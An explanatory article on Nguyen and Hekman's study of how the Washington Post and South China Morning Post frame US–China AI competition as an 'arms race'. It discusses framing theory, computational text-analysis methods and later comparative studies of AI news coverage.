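# Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman on US–China AI competition as an arms race in the news

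## What the study asked and why

Since about 2017, politicians, executives and journalists have often described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China as a race, and sometimes as an arms race. In *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, published in the journal Global Media and China in March 2022, Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman asked how the Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post portray the two countries' competition for leadership in AI. Nguyen then worked at Utrecht University and Hekman at the University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, both in the Netherlands.

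For the arms-race study, the two researchers analysed 3,055 news texts, partly by hand and partly with software that searches for listed words and names. They found that the newspapers largely agreed about what AI can do but differed over its risks and conflicts. This account relies on the study's published abstract, which doesn't include the dates of the texts or the number from each newspaper.

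### Where the arms-race label came from

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced the goal of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) write in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* that some Americans took this as a sign that China meant to compete, and as the start of a new period of technological rivalry. The three, who worked at the research organisation RAND, looked for the start of that rivalry by searching a database of research abstracts for AI topics, year by year from 1962 to 2018. They found no clear sign of it. The growth of Chinese output slowed to about the American rate once the two countries' totals met, around 2008, and from 2010 researchers in both countries worked on much the same topics. Ish and colleagues concluded that the two research communities were closely linked and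 seemed to develop without much regard to relations between their governments. Their data end in 2018, leave out papers in Chinese, and cover neither companies nor armies. Still, the findings are a reason to separate the question of whether the countries are racing from the one Nguyen and Hekman took up, which is whether newspapers present them as racing.

Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in the technology magazine Wired, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". Its writers, Thompson and Bremmer, referred to an essay on the dangers of AI that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had published in the Atlantic earlier that year. By midsummer, they wrote, talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was "pervasive in the US media". This was their impression, not a count, and they were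 telling a cold-war story themselves. Heeks and He do give a count for scholarship, where the phrase "AI cold war" stayed rare. Google Scholar showed 12 sources containing it in 2019 and 24 in 2023.

Heeks and He explain what "arms race" and "cold war" imply beyond "race" or "competition." A writer who describes an arms race treats the other country as a threat to national security, grave enough to call for exceptional measures. The writer also uses military ideas and images, and invites the reader to think of the United States and the Soviet Union. None of this follows merely from two countries or two companies wanting to be first.

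### What a frame is

Media researchers call such choices framing. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects more prominent than others. Robert Entman gave a much-cited definition in a 1993 article, republished in Danish as *Framing* (2015). Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the original English, in which to frame is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them "more salient" in a text. The writer thereby promotes one or more of a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. "Salient" here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact salient by putting it first, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

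Entman's own example is the cold-war frame, which he wrote had until recently dominated foreign news in the United States. In that frame, certain events abroad, such as civil wars, were problems caused by communist rebels, whose atheist aggression deserved condemnation, and the remedy was American support for the other side. Anyone who writes of an "AI cold war" can reuse all of these elements.

What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman observed that in the months before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two options, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly featured in the debate, so a reader could have followed the coverage closely and seen plenty of disagreement without coming across that option.

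To see how this works with AI, suppose a Chinese company announces a new chip and says it matches the best American ones. Three reporters cover the announcement.

- The first uses an arms-race frame. Her opening line has Beijing closing the gap with Washington. She quotes a retired general on what the chip could do for missile guidance. The problem is a lost military lead, the cause is the ambition of the Chinese state, and the people she quotes want tighter export controls.
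- The second uses a business frame. He starts with the fall in a rival chipmaker's share price and talks to a fund manager and to a company that rents out computing power. The problem is the cost and supply of chips. If there is a remedy, it is to invest, or to switch suppliers.
- The third uses a governance frame. She wants to know who will test the AI systems that the chip makes possible, and whether any rule reaches across the border. A regulator and a safety researcher get the quotations. The remedy is oversight, perhaps by both countries together.

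Every sentence in all three articles could be true. The frames also overlap. If the second reporter builds his article around the Chinese company's struggle with an American one, he is using a competition frame, which presents AI development as a contest between countries or companies. The arms-race frame is a competition frame that uses the language of military rivalry, and his article contains none of that language.

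The abstract of the arms-race study does not define a frame, but Nguyen and Hekman's other 2022 study, *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, does. That study, which covers 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and the technology site Gizmodo, defines framing as "emphasis in salience of some elements of a story above others". This definition, borrowed from earlier researchers, is narrower than Entman's because it leaves out causes, judgements and remedies and considers only which elements get the most weight. That makes it more practical for computer analysis, since a computer can count how often "military" occurs in 3,000 articles more easily than it can work out whom each article blames. However, an article written to mock the idea of an AI arms race may use much the same vocabulary as one that promotes it, which makes the two hard to tell apart by word counts.

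Neither definition establishes how a frame affects readers. Wording can influence people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice of two programmes. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22 per cent chose it. But Entman also warns that a frame found in a text may not affect what the audience thinks, since readers bring ideas of their own. The arms-race study provides evidence of how two newspapers presented AI, and any claim about what their readers came to believe would need other evidence.

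### Why compare two newspapers

Entman says frames exist in four places: the writer, the text, the reader and the culture. He describes a culture as a stock of frames that most people in a group commonly use. So if a researcher studies only American newspapers and finds that they write about AI as a threat, the reason could be something about AI or something about American newspapers. The researcher needs coverage of the same subject from other countries to begin to tell which.

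Nguyen and Hekman treat their two newspapers as parts of different discourse cultures. A discourse culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions by which a society's media discuss public matters, and it is broader than the debate on any one topic. Hellmueller, Lischka and Humprecht (2021), in *Shaping (non)-discursive social media spaces*, include both the professional routines of journalists and the everyday habits of citizens. They draw on an older comparison of the abortion debate in Germany and the United States, in which the two societies differed over who had standing to speak. Officials and party politicians, supported by experts, dominated the debate in the German media. The American media gave more room to ordinary citizens and to groups outside politics. *Journalistic Practices*, a study of European political news, argues that such habits last because journalists keep renewing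 them in their daily work, where outsiders can also observe them.

However, Hellmueller and colleagues looked at comments on the Facebook pages of three news outlets in each country and found that the outlet, as well as the country, shaped how people argued. The arms-race study has only one newspaper on each side, so it can't separate differences between the United States and Hong Kong from differences between two newsrooms with their own editors, owners and readers. Hepp (2009), in *Transculturality as a Perspective*, had already cautioned researchers against treating patterns in the media as characteristic of a nation, because some may belong to professional cultures of journalism that cross borders. A technology reporter in Hong Kong may have more in common with one in Washington than with a political columnist at their own paper.

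The study also considers how news affects the events it covers. Mediatisation is the growing role of media in other areas of society, which leads politicians, companies and diplomats to act with coverage in mind. A government that publishes a national AI strategy expects headlines, and officials abroad may react to those headlines before reading the strategy. If states conduct their rivalry partly through the press in this way, press coverage of the rivalry is part of it.

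"Localising" a global technology trend means giving it a meaning for readers in one place. *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data* (Nguyen, 2023), which cites Nguyen's work with Hekman on technology news and geopolitics, mentions two examples. When the mobile game Pokémon GO was popular worldwide, Israeli news media turned it into a scare about health and safety. In Germany, coverage of online privacy became more nuanced over time. A Taiwanese newspaper covering the invented chip would probably lead with the consequences for Taiwan's own chip factories. Researchers can see localising only by comparing one local version with another, which is perhaps the best argument for the study's design.

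### The two newspapers

The Washington Post, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, has been the leading newspaper in the US capital for decades. In February 2026 the company cut a third of its workforce (Folkenflik, 2026, *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce*). The executive editor, Matt Murray, called this "a strategic reset" that the newspaper needed to compete in the era of AI. Bahgat (2026) reported in *Washington Post begins large-scale layoffs* that overseas reporters were among the staff most affected. The publisher, Will Lewis, resigned the same month, and in September the company gave the job to Jeff D'Onofrio, who had been filling in (Chitwood, 2026, *Washington Post Names Jeff D'Onofrio Publisher and CEO*).

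The Washington Post has also lost subscribers. WHYY's *Washington Post says one-third of its staff across all departments is being laid off* attributes this partly to decisions by Bezos, who withheld an endorsement of Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election and made the liberal opinion pages more conservative. All of this happened after Nguyen and Hekman published, so their results describe an earlier Washington Post, with a larger staff and different opinion pages.

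The South China Morning Post is an English-language newspaper that first appeared in Hong Kong in 1903. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp once owned it, and businessman Robert Kuok's Kerry Group was later its largest shareholder, according to the company's own history, *Our Company*. In December 2015 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba agreed to buy the newspaper. ChinaFile's *R.I.P. SCMP?* (2015) reported that the news raised fears of growing mainland influence over Hong Kong and its free press. Alibaba has owned the newspaper since 2016, and Joe Tsai is chairman of both, according to GXpress' *Alibaba chair Tsai names Tam as SCMP publisher* (2025).

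Much of its audience is abroad. In its *Corporate Overview*, the publisher reports a "global reach" of 35 million, without defining the term, and readers in 190 countries. People in Hong Kong read 4.8 million of its article pages a month. Most of its more than 650 staff work in the city, and it also has teams in mainland China, Singapore and the United States.

Both newspapers have owners with a financial interest in AI. Alibaba develops AI models, and Heeks and He list Amazon among the firms that won multi-billion-dollar Pentagon contracts as the US military turned to AI. Readers therefore have the same reason to ask whether each owner has influenced its paper's coverage, though these interests don't show that either has.

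Their political settings are much less alike. The limits set by Hong Kong's National Security Law, which followed the 2019 protests, are vague, and journalists there censor themselves more as a result, according to Reuters Institute's *Hong Kong*. A court has sentenced Jimmy Lai, founder of the defunct pro-democracy newspaper Apple Daily, to 20 years in prison. Reporters Without Borders ranks the city 140th of 180 places for press freedom.

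The South China Morning Post cannot stand for the Chinese media in general. News from Hong Kong outlets may not circulate on the mainland at all, as the Reuters Institute notes, so the newspaper is not what mainland readers see. Its coverage also differs from that of the mainland's official press. *Multiculturalism in media representation* compared its coverage of the US–China trade war with that of China Daily, a state-run newspaper that also publishes in English. China Daily's reporting was nationalistic and overly positive about Chinese policy, while the South China Morning Post carried competing views on China's economic reforms and the openness of its market. That study concerns trade, and a newspaper might cover AI differently. But a researcher who wanted to know how the mainland press presents the AI contest to its own public would have to read mainland newspapers, most of them in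 Chinese.

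## How articles are turned into frames

Nguyen and Hekman used a dictionary method with named entity recognition for the automated part of their arms-race study. In a dictionary method, researchers list words and phrases for each theme, and software counts the theme as present in any text that contains one of them. Named entity recognition software finds names in a text and labels them as people, places or organisations.

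Nguyen and Hekman describe their method in much more detail in their other 2022 study, which covers the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo (the four-outlet study). The two studies may have used different methods. In the four-outlet study, a clustering program produced the frames, and a dictionary was used only to find mentions of risks. The abstract of the arms-race study mentions a dictionary but no clustering.

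### Choosing articles and words

For the four-outlet study, Nguyen and Hekman searched for "AI", "A.I." and "artificial intelligence" in articles from January 2010 to May 2021. They kept an article if these terms occurred at least twice in the body, or once in the title or short description. The Guardian supplied the most articles, 1,249, and the New York Times the fewest, 454.

They then reduced each article to its nouns, verbs and adjectives, and each word to its basic form, so that "robot" and "robots" counted as the same word. They dropped words that occurred in fewer than five articles or in more than 40 per cent of them, since very rare words can't link many articles and very common ones don't help to tell them apart. This works well for a mixed collection, but if every article were about China and the United States, the 40 per cent limit would remove "China". That may be one reason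 to prefer a dictionary for that subject.

This stage discards word order. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2009), in *Scoring, term weighting and the vector space model*, point out that a program that only counts words treats "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary" as identical. The same is true of "China overtakes America" and "America overtakes China". Counting single words also breaks up phrases. "Arms race" becomes "arm" and "race", but "arm" also appears in articles about factory robots, and "race" in articles about facial recognition and ethnicity.

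### Weighting the words

The next step gives each remaining word a weight in each article. Nguyen and Hekman used TF-IDF, short for "term frequency-inverse document frequency". The usual formula is:

weight = tf × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the article, N is the number of articles in the collection, and df is the number of articles that contain the word. A word gets a high weight if it occurs often in this article and in few others.

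Suppose one article in a collection of 100 is about military drones and uses the words "drone" and "government" five times each. If 10 articles contain "drone", its weight in this article is 5 × ln(100/10), or about 11.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. If 40 articles contain "government", its weight is 5 × ln(100/40), or about 4.6. If one more article contained "government", the 40 per cent rule would remove the word. A word found in all 100 articles would score zero even without the rule, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

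Counting the articles that contain a word, rather than its total occurrences, helps show which words indicate an article's subject. In a large collection of Reuters news that Manning and colleagues use as an example, "try" and "insurance" occur almost equally often, 10,422 and 10,440 times. But "try" is spread over 8,760 articles and "insurance" over only 3,997, so "insurance" is a better clue to what an article covers.

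### Sorting the articles into clusters

Each article is now a list of numbers, one for each word, which a program can treat as a point in space. Articles that use similar words lie close together. Even a few words can be enough to tell which texts are similar. Manning and colleagues compare three novels using only the counts of "affection", "jealous" and "gossip". On a scale where 1 means the same mix of these words, Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* scores 0.999 with her *Pride and Prejudice* and 0.888 with Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*.

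Nguyen and Hekman grouped the articles using k-means clustering, in which the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The program starts with k centres and assigns each article to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its articles and reassigns the articles, repeating both steps until no article changes cluster.

The researcher still has to choose k, the number of clusters. More clusters nearly always fit the articles more tightly, so researchers often try several values and look for the point after which another cluster improves the fit only slightly. This is called the "elbow method" because the point looks like a bent elbow on a graph. Nguyen and Hekman settled on 14 clusters and treated each one as a frame.

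The researchers, not the program, named the clusters, using the ten most prominent words in each as a guide. Some labels were straightforward, such as "Autonomous Vehicles & Robots" for a cluster with "car", "driving", "driverless" and "road". The label that matters most here is less obvious. The researchers chose "China, International Politics & A.I. Competition" for a cluster whose ten words were "Chinese", "government", "American", "administration", "trade", "security", "national", "tech", "country" and "foreign". None of these words means competition. The label may suit the articles well, but someone else might have chosen "Trade and Foreign Policy", which would give anyone who saw only the label a different idea of the coverage. "War" is among the top ten words of another cluster, "A.I. Weapons".

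Some researchers also doubt that such clusters are frames at all. Otmakhova, Khanehzar and Frermann (2024), in *Media Framing*, surveyed 152 papers on computational framing research and found that studies of emphasis almost always use topics as a stand-in for frames. They argue that a topic becomes a frame only when the writer could have presented the same matter in a competing way. "Chinese AI policy" is a topic by this standard, and "China is racing to overtake us" is a frame, because another writer could describe the same policy as an attempt to modernise hospitals. *Media Framing through the Lens of Event-Centric Narratives* (2024) makes the related argument that a few keywords can't show how a writer selects and arranges material to make a case.

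K-means also puts every article into exactly one cluster, even if it could belong in two, as an article on Chinese military drones could belong under China or under weapons. Nguyen and Hekman acknowledge that the borders between their frames are fuzzy. An article that merely mentions AI also gets a frame, and such articles may be common. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) collected 2,594 articles containing "artificial intelligence" from American, British, German and Swiss newspapers. Their coders excluded about 1,000 of these because they only mentioned AI in passing, for example by noting that a company worked in the field.

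### Counting with a dictionary

Nguyen and Hekman used a dictionary of phrases to find mentions of four data risks, Nguyen's term for harms from data-driven technology. They first read 180 articles closely and noted phrases that signalled each risk. "Cyber-attack" stood for cybercrime and cyberwar, "fake news" for information disorder, "privacy" for surveillance, and "racism" for data bias. Software then searched all 3,098 articles for the phrases, so an advertiser's claim that a new phone protects your privacy would count as a reference to surveillance.

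A dictionary for conflict between the United States and China could work in the same way. Suppose one list contains names for the United States, such as "Washington" and "American", a second contains names for China, such as "Beijing" and "Chinese", and a third contains conflict words, such as "arms race", "threat" and "battle". The software counts a sentence as conflict if it finds an entry from each list. Now take this invented sentence:

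> Washington should stop talking about an arms race with Beijing, the senator said, because American laboratories depend on Chinese scientists.

The software finds "Washington" and "American" on the first list, "Beijing" and "Chinese" on the second, and "arms race" on the third, so it counts the sentence as conflict. But the senator is rejecting the idea of an arms race, and a reader would probably classify the sentence as cooperation.

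The software can just as easily miss a sentence about competition. "Chinese laboratories are six months behind the American ones and catching up" contains no word from the third list. The researcher could add "catching up", but then the software would also count an article that names both countries and describes a patient catching up on sleep with the help of an app.

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and the senator mentions "arms race" without using it to describe the world. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can make this distinction. They gave the models hateful or false statements, along with replies that repeated parts of those statements to rebut them. GPT-4, the best model in the test, mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate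 speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation. Newer models may do better, but a word list can't make the distinction at all. A list containing "arms race" would count the phrase even in the title of Nguyen and Hekman's study, where it is in quotation marks and followed by a question mark.

Human coders can follow subtler rules. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, used articles marked up by people to train a system to find phrases that present AI development as a competition. The coders counted "outpacing" because it implies a rival. They did not count "trade war" in a sentence unrelated to AI. They also excluded "under fire" and "besieged" in a sentence about one company's troubles, because these words don't imply a contest. A list of military words would have got all three cases wrong, because it would have missed "outpacing" and included the others.

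### What named entity recognition adds

A name such as "Washington" may refer to the US government, a city, a state, the first president or the Washington Post. Named entity recognition uses the surrounding words to choose among labels such as place, person and organisation, so it can at least distinguish the newspaper from the capital. A researcher can then count how often each country or company appears and see which words appear near it.

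Nguyen and Hekman use the term "named entity recognition" more broadly in the four-outlet study. They apply it to picking out nouns, verbs and adjectives, which most specialists would call part-of-speech tagging, and to matching the listed risk phrases. So in the abstract of the arms-race study, the term could refer to finding names, matching phrases, or both.

Even when the software finds the right names, it may not show what part they play in an article. Zai and colleagues compared named entity recognition with hand coding to see who gets a say in news about AI. Political actors made up 32.8 per cent of the voices in the software's results and 3.2 per cent in the human coders' results. The gap arose partly because the coders recorded who was interpreting AI, often the journalist, whose name rarely appears in the text. The software counted named people and bodies that were the subject of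 a sentence, whether or not they were speaking. If a newspaper often wrote "Xi wants" and "Trump announced", the software would count many political voices even if the reporters did all the interpreting.

### Checking the software against readers

To test their results, Nguyen and Hekman had two researchers read a random sample of 210 articles and code the main frame and the risks in each. The researchers agreed with the software on the frame in 90 per cent of cases, and about as often on the risks.

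They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for the two readers and the software together. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, tested several programs on news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. A simple program that relied on word counts agreed with the human coding 83 per cent of the time, but scored only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Most of the frames were rare, and a program can reach high agreement on a rare frame by nearly always marking it absent.

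Nguyen and Hekman's 90 per cent agreement is much better evidence. With 14 frames of the sizes they report, two coders who assigned frames at random in those proportions would agree only about 12 per cent of the time. But the sample is small for any single frame. The China cluster holds 112 of the 3,098 articles, so a random sample of 210 would contain about seven or eight of them. The check therefore gives good reason to trust the sorting as a whole, but little evidence about how accurately articles were sorted into that cluster.

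International politics may also be harder to code than other subjects. In the mpox study, the frame on global relations, which covered both cooperation and national self-interest, had the lowest kappa of the seven frames both in the first round of human coding (0.39) and after the coders discussed their disagreements (0.71). Claude Sonnet 4, the best language model Kunjar and colleagues tried, scored 0.51 on it, though stronger models have come out since.

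### Metaphor and other limits

Nguyen and Hekman acknowledge that all four outlets in the study are American or British and publish in English, and that the results are mostly descriptive. They call for more research on audiences and on how journalists see their own work.

They also write that the method is not well suited to analysing recurring metaphors in depth. This is the most serious limit for a study of the "new arms race", because the phrase is often a metaphor and a dictionary counts literal and metaphorical uses alike. Literally, an arms race is a build-up of weapons by rival states, each reacting to the other. A general who warns of an arms race in autonomous drones uses the phrase more or less in that sense, while a business reporter who writes of an arms race between two search engines uses it as a metaphor. A reporter who writes that American and Chinese laboratories are in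 an arms race may mean something in between.

Other writers can evoke the same picture without the phrase, for instance by calling a Chinese breakthrough a "Sputnik moment". That would remind many American readers of the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 and the fear of falling behind that followed. The software will find it only if somebody put "Sputnik" on the list. Few researchers have tried to solve this problem. Only 7 per cent of the papers that Otmakhova and colleagues surveyed examine metaphor or other linguistic devices that turn a topic into a frame.

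Nguyen and Hekman recommend combining the counts with close reading, such as critical discourse analysis, which examines how language reflects and supports power. The arms-race study includes analysis by hand, and a person reading the senator's sentence could easily tell which side she was on.

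## What the two newspapers emphasised, and what later studies show

In the arms-race study, Nguyen and Hekman found that both newspapers present AI as a versatile technology with a lot of potential. The Washington Post appears more critical of it, while the South China Morning Post presents it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. They describe the differences over risks and conflicts as clear and cultural.

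This finding doesn't show that the Post had more arms-race talk, because criticising AI is different from criticising China. A columnist who thinks that chatbots are oversold and that facial recognition harms minorities may not care which country gets ahead. Another columnist, who wants AI in every office and barracks by next year so that Beijing doesn't get there first, is enthusiastic about AI and also uses an arms-race frame. If anything, a reporter who presents AI as a source of global influence can use a competition frame without criticising the technology, since countries compete for influence.

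Both newspapers still use the language of racing. In the South China Morning Post, Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose*, reported a warning by Huang Ping, a public policy scholar in Shenzhen, that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security. The headline puts "knockout game" in quotation marks, but not "AI race". In June 2026 the American newspaper, the Post, published an article by Tan and Li, *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*, which opens with a "competition for global dominance" but goes on to describe Chinese companies that see themselves as running a different race, for customers who want a cheaper model that is good enough. In this case the Hong Kong newspaper published the alarming article, while the American one published the business story. Two articles can't establish either newspaper's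 habits, but they illustrate how much variation between articles an average difference can hide.

### Risks that accompany the rivalry in Western news

In their four-outlet study, Nguyen and Hekman write that the US–China rivalry attracted media attention from around 2016, partly through claims about a new arms race or an AI cold war. Their cluster on China and AI competition makes up only 3.6 per cent of the articles. The table compares how often articles in that cluster and in the whole sample mention each data risk.

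| Data risk | China cluster (112 articles) | Whole sample (3,098 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime and cyberwar | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Surveillance | 55.4% | 24.4% |
| Data bias | 39.3% | 30.1% |
| Information disorder | 8.0% | 9.0% |

The largest difference is for cyberattacks, which articles in the China cluster mention nearly three times as often as articles in the whole sample. The next highest rate is only 27.3 per cent, in the cluster on AI weapons. Articles in the China cluster mention surveillance more than twice as often as the whole sample, though articles on AI governance mention it slightly more often. The difference for data bias is much smaller.

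One plausible reason is that cyberattacks and surveillance have a culprit, who in an article about two rival powers can be the other government. Data bias usually has no such culprit, since a company whose hiring program rejects women, for example, probably didn't intend it to. But the study can't confirm this, because dictionary-based word counts don't show who is accusing whom.

All four outlets are American or British, so these figures can't show how the South China Morning Post differs. Its reporters might mention cyberattacks just as often but blame American hackers, or they might rarely mention cyberattacks.

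Newspapers well beyond these two also cover the rivalry between China and the United States. Mota (2026), in *Weapon, wonder or both?*, analysed 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve newspapers, six from the Global North and six from the Global South. The rivalry was one of the main themes, and journalists often described it in terms of a technological race, strategic competition and national security.

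### A comparison of twelve newspapers

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides a more direct test of the contrast, since its sample includes both the Post and the South China Morning Post. Piper and Pearman collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and a comparison group of 4,000 contained the search terms but had a different main subject. The North American AI articles include 570 from the Post, and the rest are from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Canada's Globe and Mail. Their China region consists of 986 AI articles from the South China Morning Post and 700 from China Daily. The other regions are India and the Middle East.

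Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rather than word counts. The models stated the moral of each article in one sentence and then reduced it to a few keywords. For an article about a biased hiring program, the moral might be that companies should test software before trusting it with people's careers, and the keywords might be "responsibility" and "fairness". Both are on a list of 13 words that count as caution. Another list has ten words that count as innovation, including "growth", "progress" and "opportunity".

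This method avoids one weakness of dictionaries, because a language model can take account of what an article argues. The senator who rejected talk of an arms race would probably be classed under "cooperation". But the lists are also crude, because "security" counts as caution, so an article urging the United States to build military AI before China does could count as a cautionary tale.

The results fit the arms-race study. North American articles more often had keywords such as "skepticism", "risk", "greed" and "bias", and less often "development", "prosperity" and "progress". "Competitiveness" was also less common in them, another reason not to equate criticism of AI with talk of a race. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1 per cent of North American AI articles portrayed AI negatively, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions.

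Piper and Pearman doubt that this has much to do with AI, because North American articles in the comparison group were also more often negative, at 40.8 per cent against 14.9 to 24.5 per cent elsewhere. Before they adjusted for sentiment, AI articles from North America were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary keyword. After the adjustment, which in effect compares negative articles with negative ones and positive with positive, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They conclude that general negativity in North American news largely explains its caution about AI.

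The evidence doesn't quite support that. The sentiment they measured was each article's stance on AI, not its general mood. Suppose an editor in Washington commissions an investigation into biased hiring software, and an editor in Hong Kong commissions a profile of the company that makes it. The first article will be negative about AI and cautionary, and the second will probably be neither. If a researcher compares the investigation only with equally negative articles from Hong Kong, the comparison leaves out the difference between the two editors, which is part of what the researcher wanted to explain. Piper and Pearman themselves warn that such an analysis can't establish causation.

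The comparison group has a related problem. The sentiment questions in the study's appendix are about how an article represents AI, and the appendix lists no other question for articles on different subjects. The search for "AI" picked up some articles about Air India, and it is hard to interpret a model's answer on whether an article about an airline represents AI negatively. So the 40.8 per cent figure may not be a good measure of how gloomy North American news is in general.

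Even at face value, the figures suggest that the newspapers in the China group treat AI as a special case. The coefficients that Piper and Pearman publish imply that 12.8 per cent of this group's AI articles were negative, the lowest share of any group, compared with 24.5 per cent of its other articles, the highest share outside North America. The negative share was thus about half as large for AI as for other subjects, whereas in North America it was only about a fifth smaller. A general difference in negativity can't account for that. Among AI articles with the same sentiment, the odds of a cautionary keyword were also about a third lower in the China group than in North America, while the odds in the Middle East were almost the same as in North America.

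These results compare regions rather than individual newspapers. The Post contributed only a fifth of the North American AI articles, and state-run China Daily contributed more than 40 per cent of the Chinese ones. In the study of trade-war coverage described earlier, China Daily was much more one-sided than the South China Morning Post. If the same is true of AI coverage, the Hong Kong newspaper is closer to the Post than the regional figures suggest. Piper and Pearman have released their labelled data, so another researcher could compare the two newspapers directly.

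### Differences between American newspapers

American newspapers don't all write about AI as the Post does. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles on AI that the Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Nguyen also co-wrote the arms-race study. Three graduate students read the articles and recorded whether each emphasised AI's drawbacks or its benefits more.

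Costs dominated in 50 per cent of the Post's articles and benefits in 29 per cent. The figures were 43 and 38 per cent for the New York Times, and 27 and 58 per cent for the Wall Street Journal. The sample has only 48 articles from the Post and 60 from the New York Times, so the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. The 23-point gap in cost-dominated articles between the Post and the Wall Street Journal is much less likely to be.

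The three newspapers also emphasised different things. The Post more often discussed power, regulation, oversight and ethics, while the New York Times paid more attention to what the technology couldn't yet do. The Wall Street Journal put more emphasis on economic benefits, which Nguyen and Hekman also found in the South China Morning Post.

The Post appears critical even compared with another American newspaper, so part of its contrast with the South China Morning Post may have nothing to do with Hong Kong. If Nguyen and Hekman had chosen the Wall Street Journal as their American newspaper, they might have found a much smaller contrast and been less tempted to describe it as "cultural differences".

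### Possible explanations

Culture is still a plausible explanation. Piper and Pearman found little negative AI news in any of their three regions outside North America, and Mota found that newspapers in the Global South express the most hope for AI, especially as a way to develop faster and depend less on foreign technology. Journalists in a country that hopes to catch up have a reason to write about AI as an opportunity. But "culture" can easily become a label for the difference rather than an explanation of it. A researcher would have to identify a specific habit or belief, such as American editors thinking that a good technology story needs a victim, and show that it affects coverage at several newspapers. She would also have to explain why it is absent or weaker at the Wall Street Journal.

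One such habit is a general preference for bad news, which probably explains some of the contrast. That preference would make the Post gloomier than the South China Morning Post on trade or transport too, by about as much as it is on AI. Piper and Pearman's comparison group partly supports this, though the doubts about what their models measured still apply.

Ownership is a less promising explanation, at least in its simplest form. Both owners have a financial interest in AI, yet the Post was the more critical newspaper. Perhaps only one owner influences coverage, but then the explanation depends on why the owners behave differently.

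Political constraint could help explain the Hong Kong coverage. China's government has made leadership in AI a national goal, so journalists who want to stay out of trouble can safely praise the technology. That would fit the unusually favourable treatment of AI in Piper and Pearman's China group, although China Daily might account for much of it. However, Indian newspapers aren't subject to Hong Kong's National Security Law, and no more than 14.7 per cent of their AI articles were negative, so journalists evidently don't need that law to write favourably about AI. The law's effects would probably be clearest in coverage of particular subjects, such as Chinese police use of facial recognition, and an average over all AI news could hide them.

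The Wall Street Journal's results make business focus a strong candidate explanation. Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles tended to portray AI more favourably when they were about semiconductors, finance, retail or healthcare, and less favourably when they were about politics, law, media or entertainment. One newspaper can therefore look more critical than another because of the subjects it covers, even if their reporters have identical attitudes. Suppose that, at both newspapers, 10 per cent of business articles and 50 per cent of political articles are negative about AI. If three-quarters of one newspaper's AI articles are about politics and the rest are about business, 40 per cent of its AI coverage will be negative. If the other newspaper has the opposite mix, 20 per cent of its AI coverage will be negative.

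Coverage also varies with the sources reporters quote. Vicsek and colleagues looked at whether articles quoted people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who were developing it. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of the articles that quoted only such people and in 12 per cent of those that quoted none. Costs dominated in 63 per cent of the articles that cited politicians or officials. A Washington newspaper is close to many politicians, which alone might make its AI coverage more critical.

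Race language can also come from the people journalists quote. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot in January 2025, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". CJR, an American magazine about journalism, observed that much of the media coverage took a similar geopolitical view. The phrase "knockout game" in the South China Morning Post likewise came from a source, Huang Ping.

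But reporters choose their sources. A reporter planning an exposé will call an activist, so the article's critical angle may have led to the activist being quoted, rather than the other way round. Reporters also differ in how they use the same kind of source. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, costs still dominated in 38 per cent of those in the New York Times, against 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues found that journalists were adding their own criticisms in such articles.

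A few reporters may strongly influence these results. In the four-outlet study, Nguyen and Hekman counted close to 200 AI articles by one reporter, Cade Metz, who wrote for both Wired and the New York Times. If one or two people write much of a newspaper's AI news, the effects of their interests and contacts can be mistaken for traits of the newspaper, or even of the country.

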